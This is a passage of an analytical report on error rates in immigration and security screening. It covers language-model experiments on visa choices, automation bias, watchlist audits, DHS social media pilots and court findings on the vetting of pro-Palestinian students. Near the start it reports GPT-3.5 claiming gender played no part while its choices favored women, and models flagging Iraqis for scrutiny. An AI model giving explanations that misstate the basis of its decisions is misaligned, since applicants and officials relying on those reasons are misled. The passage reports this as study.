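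| A doctor over a janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| Someone with a job contract over someone who will look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| A fluent English speaker over someone using an interpreter | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| An Iraqi over an Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The models' choices mostly leaned the same way as people's, but much more strongly. Job plans had the most influence on the choices of all three. Survey participants were somewhat less likely to pick an applicant who had once entered the country illegally, while GPT-4 rejected such applicants almost every time.

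Nationality was the exception, because the survey participants marked Iraqis down heavily and neither model did. In separate interviews, however, the models' answers suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need "additional scrutiny and security checks". GPT-3.5 also answered that gender should play no part in the decision, though its choices favored women. A model's explanation for a decision may therefore be a poor guide to what produced it, which would matter if an agency used a model to write reasons for a refusal.

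Mao and Zhao conclude that language models have significant potential in immigration work, but their experiment offers little support for this. It had no right answers, only the preferences of people playing the role of officials. Real officers have to apply legal criteria, which don't include a preference for doctors over janitors. The profiles also contained nothing the applicants had said or posted.

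### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the software's output, but that person may show automation bias, the tendency to go along with software even when there is good evidence that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested for this bias in 27 radiologists, who read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

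The radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, regardless of their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. They were specialists looking at the original image, without the quotas that visa officers can face.

Reading a scan differs from reading a student's posts, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they give a sense of scale for the screening example with 108 true flags and about 12,000 false ones. A reviewer who kept 82% of the true flags and rejected 46% of the false ones, roughly the rates of the most experienced radiologists, would raise precision from 0.9% to only 1.3%.

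*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed a prediction no more closely when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to single out families, many of them immigrants, for suspected benefit fraud.

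The Dutch result shows that those participants didn't trust advice more because it came from a machine, but not that they would catch mistakes. An official who trusts software as much as a colleague's memo may still approve a mistaken flag, and will do so more often if checking it requires finding an Arabic speaker.

### How often human officers are wrong

Imperfect software could still improve on the people who now do the work. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) offers some evidence about those people from 12,375 rulings that the USCIS appeals office issued between 2005 and 2026. All the rulings concern employment-based green card petitions, either for people with "extraordinary ability" or for people who want the government to waive the job offer requirement in the national interest.

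The dataset gives "reversal rates" for the service centers that made the original decisions, from 36.0% for Vermont to 54.4% for California. The paper doesn't define a reversal, but these rates are too high to count only overturned decisions. The appeals office upheld 5.4% of appeals and sent another 7.9% back for further work. It disagreed with the original officer at least in part in 41.5% of cases, so the reversal rates may count any disagreement. The office criticized the officer's reasoning in about 35% of the rulings, typically for ignoring evidence in the file or demanding evidence that the rules don't require.

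Even a clear reversal rate would not be an error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 60 of those 100 people appeal, but only 90 of the other 900 do, the office will overturn 40% of the appeals it hears, although only 10% of refusals were wrong. The reversal rate can also understate the error rate, if people with strong cases file a new petition instead of waiting for an appeal. Nobody appeals an approval, so reversal rates don't count petitions that officers wrongly granted. Differences between centers may partly reflect the petitions they receive.

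The appeals show that trained officers, working from written criteria and a file the applicant prepared, often reason in ways their own agency finds faulty. The appeals don't measure how well officers judge political speech. The labelers' disagreements are more relevant to that question, and they arose even though the labelers had training, clear instructions and no deadline at a visa window.

### What a test score says about a government tool

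Given the contest results, a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy in sorting posts about Israel and Palestine might be true, but the first question would be where the posts and labels came from. GPT-4o's results on incident databases and student newspapers suggest that a score from tidy examples can badly overstate performance on ordinary material. The tests also give reason to check any such tool for errors on sarcasm, quotations, dialect, religious language and harsh criticism of Israel.

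These tests can't establish the error rate of a tool that the government won't identify. Even knowing the product's name would not be enough, because small choices by the user change the results. When Halevy and colleagues added definitions to the prompt for a small Llama model, its false alarm rate on harmless stories rose from 1.6% to 13.4%. The government's tool could be better than anything in these tests, especially if it uses a recent model and processes whole conversations, but it could also be a keyword search.

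None of the tests used "hostile attitudes" toward the United States as its standard. Only the agency has the files for a proper test. It would need to draw a random sample of people, including many whom the software did not flag. Two officers who can read the original language would then judge each file without seeing the software's result.

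## What auditors found in watchlists and social media vetting

Government auditors can open an agency's screening files, which outside researchers cannot do. They have most closely examined the terrorist watchlist, the US government's list of known or suspected terrorists, which consular officers must check before issuing a visa. Like a social media check, the watchlist works only if officials match each record to the right person and have judged that person correctly.

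Mistaken identity means that an officer stops someone who resembles a person on the list. A record can also be wrong or out of date, with an old passport number or a suspicion that the FBI dropped years ago. Finally, a listing can be unjustified because the evidence never met the standard. Comparing two databases will catch a misspelled name but won't reveal an unjustified listing, because every detail in the record may be correct.

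### How a name gets onto the list

An intelligence or law enforcement agency first nominates a person for the watchlist. The FBI reviews purely domestic nominations. Nominations of international suspects go to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps them in its own database and sends an unclassified extract to the Terrorist Screening Center. The FBI runs the screening center, which maintains the watchlist and sends updates to the databases that other agencies search. These include the State Department's visa lookout system, the border inspection system, the No Fly List, the Selectee list of air passengers who get extra screening, and a file that police check at traffic stops.

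The usual standard for a watchlist listing is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism. The agency must have specific facts that, with reasonable inferences, point to involvement, but it does not need a charge, a conviction or a judge's approval. The government makes limited exceptions to support immigration and border screening, which let it list some noncitizens on weaker evidence.

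U.S. citizens and permanent residents made up less than 1% of the 2.5 million identities in the counterterrorism center's database in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*.

When a visa applicant's name resembles one on the watch list, the consulate has to ask Washington for a security opinion, and the FBI, the CIA and other agencies search their own files. The State Department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the resulting delay was a necessary part of applying and not an adverse action (*Terrorist Watch List Screening*, 2006). It added that most applicants go through this only once because it records the clearance in its visa database.

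### People who only share a name

GAO mainly studied mistaken identity. It interviewed officials and the security staff of five airlines, visited ports of entry in four states, read 52 complaint letters and collected the screening center's statistics. Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies sent the center tens of thousands of possible matches that they couldn't resolve or wanted it to confirm. About half of these matches were to the wrong person. Nobody knew the total number of mistaken matches, because border officers and airlines cleared many people by checking a birth date and kept no count.

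The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) gave more exact figures a year later. An inspector general is a watchdog who works inside a department but reports independently. By May 2007 the center had recorded more than 99,000 calls about possible matches. It confirmed 53.4% of them, rejected 43.4% and could not decide on the rest.

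The rejected calls come to about 43,000, or roughly 1,000 a month. In early 2007 agencies were screening some 270 million people a month, so about four screenings in a million led to a call about the wrong person. That error rate is tiny, but so few of the people screened were on the list that nearly half the calls were about the wrong person. The share would have been much higher if frontline staff had not already ruled out the obvious mismatches. This supports Taipale's argument for screening in stages, at least where a birth date can settle whether a match is correct. Even a confirmed match shows only that the traveler was the person on the list, not that the person belonged there.

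Agencies deliberately set their software to return a broad set of similar names, to allow for misspellings, because missing a listed person could be worse than delaying an innocent one. They still missed some listed people, and GAO reported in October 2007 that officials had identified some of these people only after they had flown or entered the country.

Most victims of mistaken identity lost time, and some missed flights. One international flight in December 2004 and another in May 2005 had to divert because of passengers who turned out not to be on the No Fly List. At the border, extra questioning could last several hours.

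GAO made no recommendations in 2006 because the agencies were already working on the problem. Border officials had begun marking the files of travelers they had stopped by mistake, and the Transportation Security Administration kept a list of cleared passengers for airlines to consult. In 2007, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General still found that the screening center had no policy for using past mistakes to prevent new ones. The center replied that it was designing a program to review the records behind frequent stops.

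### Errors that survived a review

The 2007 audit also tested whether the center's own quality checks worked. Auditors took 105 records that staff had routinely reviewed and compared them across the databases. In 38% of the records, they found errors or inconsistencies that the staff had missed. Identifying details differed between databases in 35 records, 7 had not reached every screening system that should have had them, and 5 had the wrong instructions for handling the person.

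The 38% came from records that had supposedly passed inspection, but it is not an error rate for the whole watchlist. The auditors chose at least some of the records by judgment, not at random, and a mismatch between two databases doesn't show which entry is wrong. Not every mismatch would have led to a wrongful stop, either.

The way staff checked records was part of the explanation. New reviewers got a few days' training before working alone. Some read every document behind a record, while others relied on a summary, and nobody regularly checked their work. Meanwhile, the watchlist was growing by more than 20,000 records a month. Between November 2006 and March 2007, the center's backlog of unresolved data problems rose from 177 to 2,514. More thorough review did produce better records. The auditors found virtually no errors in 15 records that had been reviewed this way in a special project.

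The FBI, replying for the center, accepted the recommendations but blamed much of the trouble on the original lists, which agencies had handed over without validating them. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, which printed the reply, the center had corrected some of the faulty records and begun comparing its two versions of the database every day. The center also promised to spot-check its analysts' work.

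### Old suspicions and missing suspects

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reviewed 216 terrorism investigations for *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). FBI offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis had opened or closed these investigations between fiscal year 2006 and the first half of 2008. Auditors read the case files that watchlist records came from, so they could identify outdated records that a comparison of databases would miss because the records matched everywhere.

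| What FBI policy required | Cases tested | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate the subjects of the investigation | 216 | At least one subject missing in 32 |
| Nominate them on time | 95 | Late in 74, taking 42 days on average |
| Add newly found details, such as a passport number | 12 | Not done in 8 |
| Remove subjects promptly after closing the case, with limited exceptions | 85 | Late in 61, taking 60 days on average; not done in 7 |

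The watchlist both omitted suspects and retained people who should have been removed. Nine people whose names matched those of suspects the FBI had been slow to list tried to cross the border before those suspects were added. Nine former suspects who should have been removed had 13 encounters with screeners while still listed. Screeners also mistook at least one other person for a former suspect who should no longer have been listed.

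The auditors also obtained a list of 68,669 watchlist identities attributed to the FBI. About 35% of them, nearly 24,000, had no current terrorism case code. A missing code might just be a clerical error, so the auditors checked all 101 people with such records at the three offices. The FBI was still investigating 39 of them or could otherwise justify keeping them on the list. It removed 59, who had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two were dead, and screeners had encountered ten of the others a total of 49 times.

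An encounter can be a visible stop, but it can also be a visa application that triggers a check the applicant doesn't see. The applicant may never learn that a closed investigation caused the delay.

The FBI agreed with all 16 recommendations but objected that the figures predated its reforms. It had trained more than 10,000 staff, told supervisors to check each suspect's watchlist status every 90 days, and begun a weekly search for newly opened and closed cases. It also said many of the identities weren't FBI nominations. By its count, the bureau accounted for about 2% of the roughly 400,000 people on the list.

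The objection was fair, since the new training had started after the period the auditors tested. Courthouse News reported that a later audit by the same inspector general found improvement, although adding a suspect could still take up to 17 business days, and adding a suspect's associate about 44 days. By then officials had a strong reason to add names quickly and much less reason to remove them, because in December 2009 a man whom the government already knew about, but had not put on the watchlist, had tried to blow up an airliner.

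### Did the people on the list belong there?

None of these audits measured how often the government listed someone without good reason. When the 2009 auditors compared records with case files, they checked whether the FBI had an open investigation or some other justification on file, but not whether the suspicion was sound. FBI policy required agents to nominate everyone under even a preliminary international terrorism investigation, so the auditors counted it as correct to list an innocent person under investigation and as an error to leave that person off.

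The auditors found nominations that the FBI had not properly assessed. Since 2002, the FBI's fingerprint division had forwarded the names of about 50,000 people whom the US military had detained, mostly in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Defense Department had classed them as known or suspected terrorists by its own criteria, and the FBI did not review them individually. The division had also nominated more than 1,700 people whose fingerprints came from foreign governments. One official there told the auditors that, depending on the country, the FBI did little or no analysis of its own.

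Many of these nominations included little or no explanation of the person's link to terrorism. A later reviewer would have had almost nothing to check, though that doesn't prove the people were harmless. After the auditors asked about the practice, the Defense Department agreed to submit its own nominations, and the FBI promised to review the earlier ones.

The screening center came closest to testing the listings themselves when it reviewed the No Fly List in 2006 and 2007. Analysts checked all 71,872 records using guidance from the White House's Homeland Security Council on how to apply the list's criteria. The center recommended moving 22,412 records to the less restrictive Selectee list and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. The No Fly List shrank to 34,230 records, though routine additions and deletions during the review also affected the total.

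About 38% of the records did not justify a flight ban once officials applied the criteria carefully, and 7% did not justify even extra screening. However, the center was reviewing its own work and might have been too lenient or too strict. The inspector general's staff checked 15 of the reviewed records, but only to confirm that the databases agreed and that the center had carried out its decisions.

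Complaints also exposed errors in the watchlist. In 2005 the center finished reviewing 112 complaints and removed 31 people who had been listed by mistake. Over a longer period ending in February 2007, it changed or deleted 45% of the records it reviewed in response to complaints. These figures cannot be applied to the whole list, because people complain only if they notice a problem. A change could also be as small as a corrected date of birth. Still, the center's privacy officer acknowledged that the high percentage might reflect deficiencies in the nomination process.

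The list has grown since these audits. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, put it at 1.1 million people in 2024, almost three times the 2008 estimate. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put it at about 2 million at the end of 2023. The size of the gap suggests that the two figures count different things, perhaps people and identities, since one person can have several records under different aliases.

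The board made recommendations on the watchlist but has little capacity to follow them up. All but one of its members lost their posts in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

It is also unclear how much security the list provides. In 2012 GAO said routine assessments could help show whether the watchlist was achieving its intended outcomes. An interagency committee told GAO that it was already assessing the changes that followed the 2009 bombing attempt, but gave no details.

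### The social media pilots

Watchlist auditors could compare case files with databases, but auditors at DHS found that the first social media screening programs had not collected the information needed to evaluate them.

The department expanded this work after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 and members of Congress asked whether officials should have checked the wife's online messages before she immigrated. It set up a task force and ran several pilot programs at USCIS and ICE. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the pilots in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017).

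In one pilot that began in April 2016, USCIS asked applicants for their social media details and checked them with a tool from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The agency concluded that the tool gave low "match confidence", meaning officials could not be sure an account belonged to the applicant. Staff who searched by hand got better results, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017). The numbers of accounts the tool did and did not confirm are blacked out in the published review.

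There was also no benchmark for the conclusion that confidence was low. A second article, Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017), explained that USCIS had never decided what level would count as success or failure. In another pilot, the agency used automated searches to find applicants' confirmed accounts. That pilot had no measures of success either, so the inspector general could not tell whether finding an account was a success.

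The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the social media pilots did not track whether officers had linked accounts to the right applicants, or determine whether the posts they found should be grounds for refusing someone. The department therefore could not count cases of mistaken identity or tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. Mistaken identity could easily be more common in social media vetting than in watchlist screening, because watchlist screeners can compare a traveler's birth date with the one on file, while a social media account may show only a nickname and a photograph.

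The inspector general measured the pilots against GAO's advice on testing new programs. According to a summary by HSToday, a homeland security news site, GAO advises that a pilot have clear and measurable objectives, standards for judging performance, and a plan for tracking and evaluating results. An agency can do all of this without knowing in advance who is dangerous. For instance, USCIS could have asked a sample of applicants to confirm which accounts were theirs and counted the tool's mistakes.

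DHS OIG's only recommendation was that the department set such objectives and standards with USCIS and ICE, and DHS agreed. The inspector general found only that the department could not tell whether social media screening worked, not that it had failed. But the pilots were supposed to guide a department-wide program, and the new Trump administration was already planning to expand the searches.

### What the agencies concluded themselves

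USCIS had also assessed its early work internally. Its *Review of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 2.0 Social Media Pilot* (2016), a draft from June of that year, became public through a freedom of information request. It concerns the screening of refugees, for which the agency had run several pilots with intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The pilots' stated purpose was to assess whether using social media was feasible, which would not establish whether it added anything to a decision.

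In late 2016, USCIS reported in a briefing for the incoming administration that applicants' social media accounts had yielded no clear links to national security concerns in three of four refugee pilots. That was true even of applicants whom other security checks had identified as possible threats.

This evidence counts against the searches but is not conclusive. The other checks may have flagged some of those applicants by mistake, so there was nothing to find. Others may have kept their views offline or used accounts that officials never discovered. The software was a decade older than today's, and better translation or matching might turn up more. But none of these explanations shows that the searches were useful, and a tool that cannot find accounts people want to hide will mostly produce information about people with no reason to hide anything.

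The pilots also screened for security threats, a narrower target than "hostile attitudes" or political activism. A search for harsh opinions could produce far more hits without detecting threats any better.

In April 2021, the Office of Management and Budget, which has to approve new federal forms, rejected a DHS plan to ask for social media accounts on travel and immigration forms. It said the department had not adequately shown that the information would be of practical use. Less than five years later, the same office approved a similar requirement for people already in the country.

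## What a trial revealed about the screening of student protesters

In July 2025, officials who had screened student protesters had to testify about how they did it. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association had sued over the arrests of noncitizens who supported the Palestinians or criticized Israel. A federal judge in Massachusetts heard 15 witnesses over nine days and admitted 250 exhibits, including the reports of analysis on five people the government was trying to deport. In *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (Young, 2025), he described the screening in detail and ruled that it violated the First Amendment.

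The government later accepted much of this account. In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a student newspaper and an anonymous former student challenged the laws behind the arrests. Both sides agreed on a list of facts, many of them from the AAUP testimony, and told the court they did not dispute Young's findings of fact. The AAUP case is on appeal, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a web page from the Knight Institute, which filed the suit.

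### A list of 5,000 names

The screening began in early March 2025 at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE. HSI's intelligence office has about 1,000 analysts, who usually write reports on criminal networks. Nobody had asked Peter Hatch, the office's head since 2019, to review protests before. Someone in the DHS leadership, he couldn't recall who, told him to go through the people listed on Canary Mission, an anonymously run website whose stated aim is to document people and groups that "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews" on campuses and beyond. Hatch first heard of the site that month.

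At trial, Hatch agreed that Canary Mission had supplied at least 75% of the leads. Other names came from the website of Betar US, a Zionist activist group, from HSI's leaders and apparently from the office of Tom Homan, the White House "border czar". The combined list had more than 5,000 names, including those of American citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Hatch knew his superiors would not wait six months for a handful of analysts to review it, so HSI moved people from counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cyber and trade work to a temporary "Tiger Team".

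The team wrote reports of analysis on 100 to 200 people, or about 2% to 4% of the list, and took no further action on the others. HSI's National Security Division then referred roughly 10 to 50 people to the State Department. According to the agreed facts, 25% to 30% of referrals on visa holders do not lead to a revocation or a finding that the person is deportable. In those cases the State Department either decides that the information is not significant enough or asks DHS for more.

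### Why these figures are not error rates

Analysts set aside at least 96% of the names, but Canary Mission wasn't necessarily wrong about all those people. Some were citizens. Others may have said what the website claimed without breaking any law, or may never have joined a protest. Hatch's analysts normally wrote a report on everyone they reviewed, but he understood that, because the list was so long, they should write reports only on people who had taken part in protests. This saved time, but an auditor who wanted to know why the team dropped someone would probably find no report to check.

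A report of analysis shows only that an analyst found something to write down, so it isn't a confirmed hit. The figures also exclude anyone who openly praised Hamas but never came to the attention of Canary Mission or the others supplying names.

The 25% to 30% figure measures only how often one department declined to act on another's referral, and a request for more information just postpones the decision. The figure leaves out permanent residents, who were the subjects of three of the five files at the trial. It is also unclear whether it covers only student protesters or every visa holder whom HSI refers.

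It is hard to reconcile with another of Young's findings, that the names investigators passed up the chain were "almost universally approved for adverse action". That can't be true of the whole chain, because HSI referred only half of the people its analysts had written up, even using the lowest estimate of reports and the highest estimate of referrals. At most, the finding describes what happened once a name reached the State Department.

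The two could both be right about that last step if the 25% to 30% covers all of HSI's visa referrals and the department approved protest cases more often. They could also differ if a file that the department returned and later approved counts as a rejection in one and an approval in the other. But if the percentage describes the protest cases, between about 3 and 15 of the 10 to 50 referrals led to no action, and "almost universally" is too strong. The five files in evidence can't settle this because the department acted on all of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated both statements without comparing them.

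### What counted as supporting terrorism

Hatch's analysts looked for protesters who had been violent, incited violence, obstructed other people or supported terrorist organizations. Nobody gave him a definition of such support. He testified that an analyst looks for "indicators" and "does not make the judgment" about whether an activity actually supports terrorism. The indicators ranged from a statement in favor of a terrorist leader to a donation, and he declined to give more detail. He said it was the State Department's job to decide what to do with the information.

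John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, made the decisions on visas and advised Rubio on whether to use the foreign-policy ground. Armstrong had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, although antisemitism was central to the cases he handled. He relied on what he called "a common understanding in our culture". The department has a definition on its website, with a warning that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic. Armstrong testified that antisemites sometimes claim to oppose only Israel, which he called "just a dodge".

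A lawyer then asked him whether particular statements could count as support for terrorism or otherwise lead to immigration consequences.

| Statement | Armstrong's answer |
|---|---|
| "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" | It is basically a call for the genocide of all Israelis |
| Denouncing Zionism | It could |
| Criticizing Israel's actions in Gaza | Yes, depending on the statement |
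| Calling for an arms embargo on Israel | It could |
| Calling for limits on military aid to Israel | Yes, in his opinion |
| Calling Israel an "apartheid state" | It might, depending on the whole case |

Armstrong's answers show how broadly an official could interpret "supporting terrorism", though the questions were hypothetical and his answers don't show that anyone lost a visa for wanting to limit military aid. Maureen Smith, a senior adviser in the same bureau, was more hesitant. Asked whether a student could lose a visa for nonviolent protest alone, she called it "a difficult question" and was not sure it would be a problem unless the protest supported terrorism. These officials had no shared definition to work from, unlike the trained labelers in the classifier tests.

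The officials denied that they were punishing opinions. Armstrong testified that the department had no ideological deportation policy and no policy of revoking visas for protected speech, and that nobody had ever told him to do so. Andre Watson, who runs HSI's National Security Division, said that the government does not target people solely for joining public protests, and that he had not come across any policy of deporting people for political speech during his two decades and more at the department. Armstrong also told the court that he thought a mistake could lead to an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing or those of September 11, 2001.

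Young found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had meant to make a public example of a few pro-Palestinian noncitizens to frighten the rest into silence. He agreed with the government that there was no policy of deporting them all, and called its witnesses decent and credible.

The officials' denials may have been sincere, because Armstrong had a narrow idea of speech. His notes on one case include the words "actions, not words", and he counted protesting against Israel and associating with student groups as actions. Someone who doesn't regard a protest as speech can honestly say that he has never revoked a visa over speech. But as the judge pointed out, the First Amendment also protects expressive conduct.

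### The Öztürk file

The notes were about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. In a March 2024 opinion article in the campus newspaper, she and other students criticized the university for rejecting student government resolutions that called on it to recognize a genocide in Gaza and to divest from companies with ties to Israel. In February 2025 Canary Mission posted a profile that described her as an anti-Israel activist and a supporter of the boycott movement.

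HSI analysts completed their report on March 17. They found no criminal history and attached the Canary Mission profile, the article and a news story about Tufts Students for Justice in Palestine, which the university had suspended over signs that showed weapons and called for a "student intifada". The analysts could not find pictures of such signs, and nothing in the news story concerned Öztürk.

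On March 21, Watson signed a referral letter that he had not written. The letter's case rested on a series of associations. Öztürk's article said that Graduate Students for Palestine had joined several groups, including the one later suspended, in rejecting the university's response. According to the letter, these associations might create a hostile environment for Jewish students and indicate "support for a designated terrorist organization".

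The same day, Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, reviewed the file and wrote that DHS had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity by Öztürk or of any public statement supporting terrorism. Her only link to the suspended group was her membership in Graduate Students for Palestine, which had backed the same proposals, and there was no evidence that she had taken part in whatever led to the suspension. Wilson concluded that the information did not establish any potential ineligibility for a visa.

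Wilson recommended revoking it anyway, writing that Armstrong had the discretion to do so based on "the totality of the circumstances". He proposed a "silent" revocation, apparently meaning that nobody would tell Öztürk. Armstrong approved it that day. He testified that he had thought long and hard about the case, and that the key factors were her protests against Tufts' relationship with Israel and her associations with the groups.

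Plainclothes officers arrested Öztürk near her home on March 25, eight days after the report. She was detained until a federal court ordered her release on May 9. A DHS spokesperson justified the revocation by claiming the article glorified and supported terrorists, although Wilson had found no evidence of any such statement.

Officials had the right person, and Wilson had understood what she wrote, so the department could have learned little from a more accurate classifier or a more careful reader. The review identified the weakness in the evidence, but this made no difference because the official with the final say did not need to find her ineligible. Armstrong confirmed at trial that the law lets him revoke a visa for any reason.

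### Khalil and the other files

The review of Mahmoud Khalil took two days. Khalil, a permanent resident, had been a graduate student at Columbia University and a lead negotiator for protesters there. HSI finished its report on March 6, 2025. The analysts found no criminal history, but attached news articles and social media posts about his criticism of Israel and his part in demonstrations, including an article from Canary Mission. Watson signed the referral on March 7. On March 8, Armstrong recommended using the foreign-policy ground, and Rubio agreed. Agents arrested Khalil at his apartment building that evening without prior notice.

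In the referral, HSI described Khalil as a key figure in a library occupation at Barnard College, where protesters had handed out flyers written by Hamas. It did not allege that he had handed out any himself, and Young saw no evidence that he had. But three days after the arrest, the White House press secretary told reporters that Khalil had distributed pro-Hamas flyers. In an NPR interview the same week, the deputy secretary of DHS repeatedly spoke of revoking Khalil's visa, although Khalil had a green card. Asked how Khalil had supported Hamas, the deputy secretary answered that people could see it on television.

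Canary Mission was the team's main source of names and was also used as evidence in individual files, but an article on the website can't independently confirm a lead that came from the same website. HSI sometimes acts on anonymous tips, which can be reasonable if someone then checks them. But the judge found that any online suggestion that a person was "pro-Hamas", including Canary Mission's own unsigned articles, could be a reason to refer that person's name to more senior officials.

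The file on Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at Georgetown University, shows that a claim could reach more senior officials with little checking. Officials described his father-in-law as a senior adviser to Hamas. HSI analysts also wrote that, according to open sources, Khan Suri "actively spreads Hamas propaganda". Their sources included a think tank's website, an Instagram post by someone claiming to be affiliated with it, and posts by Khan Suri that appeared to be pro-Palestinian.

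Armstrong told Rubio that his department had not independently found anything more about antisemitic conduct by Khan Suri or intimidation of Jewish students. He recommended action based on DHS's assessment, "to which we defer". Rubio's decision repeated the assessment and also deferred to DHS, although DHS's analysts had left the judgment to the State Department. Young called the review "essentially frictionless" and saw virtually no sign that anyone had questioned whether political speech could be support for terrorism.

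The government had stronger allegations in some of the other cases. Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident, faced charges of trespass, disorderly conduct and obstruction over a demonstration at Barnard. In the memo on Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student and permanent resident, Armstrong relayed an accusation that Mahdawi had told protesters to push pro-Israel students. If true, that would go well beyond expressing an opinion. But Armstrong also told Rubio that DHS had identified no other legal ground, such as material support for terrorism, for removing Chung, Khalil or Mahdawi. He warned that they would probably challenge the decisions in court.

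### No sign of AI in the findings

Officials had told Axios that AI helped to review students' accounts, but neither court mentions AI in its findings of fact or names any software that the analysts used. The record describes people working through lists, searching public sources and writing reports. The findings describe even the "Catch and Revoke" cable as an instruction to monitor visa holders through law enforcement systems and generally revoke the visas of those who misuse them.

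The analysts may still have used some of the search tools that ICE had licensed, since Hatch said only that his office used its normal methods. AI could also have played a larger part in cases that never came before either court. Rubio's count of 300 or more revoked visas in late March is at least six times the number of people HSI referred over the protests. Some of the other revocations had nothing to do with speech, since Rubio said in April that most student visa cancellations followed offenses such as drunk driving.

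People also continued to supply names. After the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau asked X users to send him comments by foreigners who praised the killing or made light of it. An AI tool could replace Canary Mission or Landau's followers as a source of names, but its mistakes would go through a review like the one Öztürk's file passed in a single day.

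## The mass termination of student records in 2025

Some of the officials reviewing student protesters one at a time were also processing other foreign students by the thousand. In March 2025 Homeland Security began running students' names through a crime database, and by early May it had terminated about 5,500 SEVIS records. Andre Watson, who signed the referrals of Khalil and Öztürk, sent the names to the State Department. His main contact there was John Armstrong, who had approved the revocation of Öztürk's visa.

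The project matched database records, so no software classified what the students had said and nobody had to interpret a post. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in one student's case traces the project to Trump's executive order on antisemitism, which links it indirectly to speech. The project also matters here because the government had to explain it in court, and its officials gave figures for each stage.

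### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

Watson described the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative" to Judge Ana Reyes on April 29, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). He said that the department's leadership had given the instruction, that his staff had made up the name, and that no document described the initiative. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks running students' names in batches through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a federal database of crime-related records. Watson had not seen a check of students on this scale in more than four years in his post.

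| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Students checked | Just under 1.3 million |
| First matches | Over 16,000 |
| Left after a first reduction | 13,900 |
| Left after identity checks, and referred to the State Department | Just over 6,400 |
| Valid visas that the State Department revoked | Over 3,000 |
| SEVIS records that the government terminated, January to early May | About 5,500 |

The last figure is an estimate by a government witness in another case. In 2024, the office that runs SEVIS started only about six terminations itself. It normally did so in emergencies, such as when a student threatened to kill a teacher.

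Watson said the State Department sent back all the names, so the two totals leave about 900 people unaccounted for. The estimate may be rough, or some students may have kept their records. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says it is unclear whether a review at either department spared anyone.

If every name removed by the identity checks was a false match, about 60% of the initial matches were to the wrong person, compared with 43% of the calls about possible watchlist matches in the 2007 audit. A later quality check found another 23 false matches, about 0.4% of the 6,400, so by the government's own count its staff identified the right person in almost every case.

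### The time spent on each student

Watson told Reyes that his staff had done a "case-by-case review" and sorted the matches by charge and outcome. They cannot have spent long on each match. Twenty employees working full time for three weeks would have had nine minutes per match, and ten employees working for two weeks would have had three. The contractors' hours would add to these times, but nobody said how many there were.

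Emails about one batch show the final steps. Watson sent the State Department 735 names at 4:58 p.m. on April 1. At 3:35 p.m. the next day, the department replied that it had run the names against its own systems. It had separated the students with valid visas, which it could revoke, from those without, whose SEVIS records it wanted Homeland Security to terminate. Fifteen minutes later, or just over a second per student, a division chief at Homeland Security ordered the termination of every record on the list, including those of students with valid visas.

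Judge Jeffrey White, who heard several of the cases in California, attributed the 15 minutes to the State Department in an opinion quoted in Reason magazine. But according to the emails from Patel's case, the State Department took almost 23 hours and Homeland Security took 15 minutes.

White also cited Watson's testimony that the only individualized assessment was whether staff had matched the right person. This makes the quick sign-off matter more, because it suggests that nobody had already decided each case properly. The testimony is consistent with what Watson told Reyes if his staff noted charges and outcomes but nobody used them to decide whether a student's record should stay active.

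### What a match meant

An entry in NCIC does not mean that someone committed a crime. Watson agreed that the database includes people who were arrested but never tried, people ticketed for reckless driving, and missing persons. He answered "That's fair" when Reyes suggested that it would be wrong to terminate students' records merely because they appear in it.

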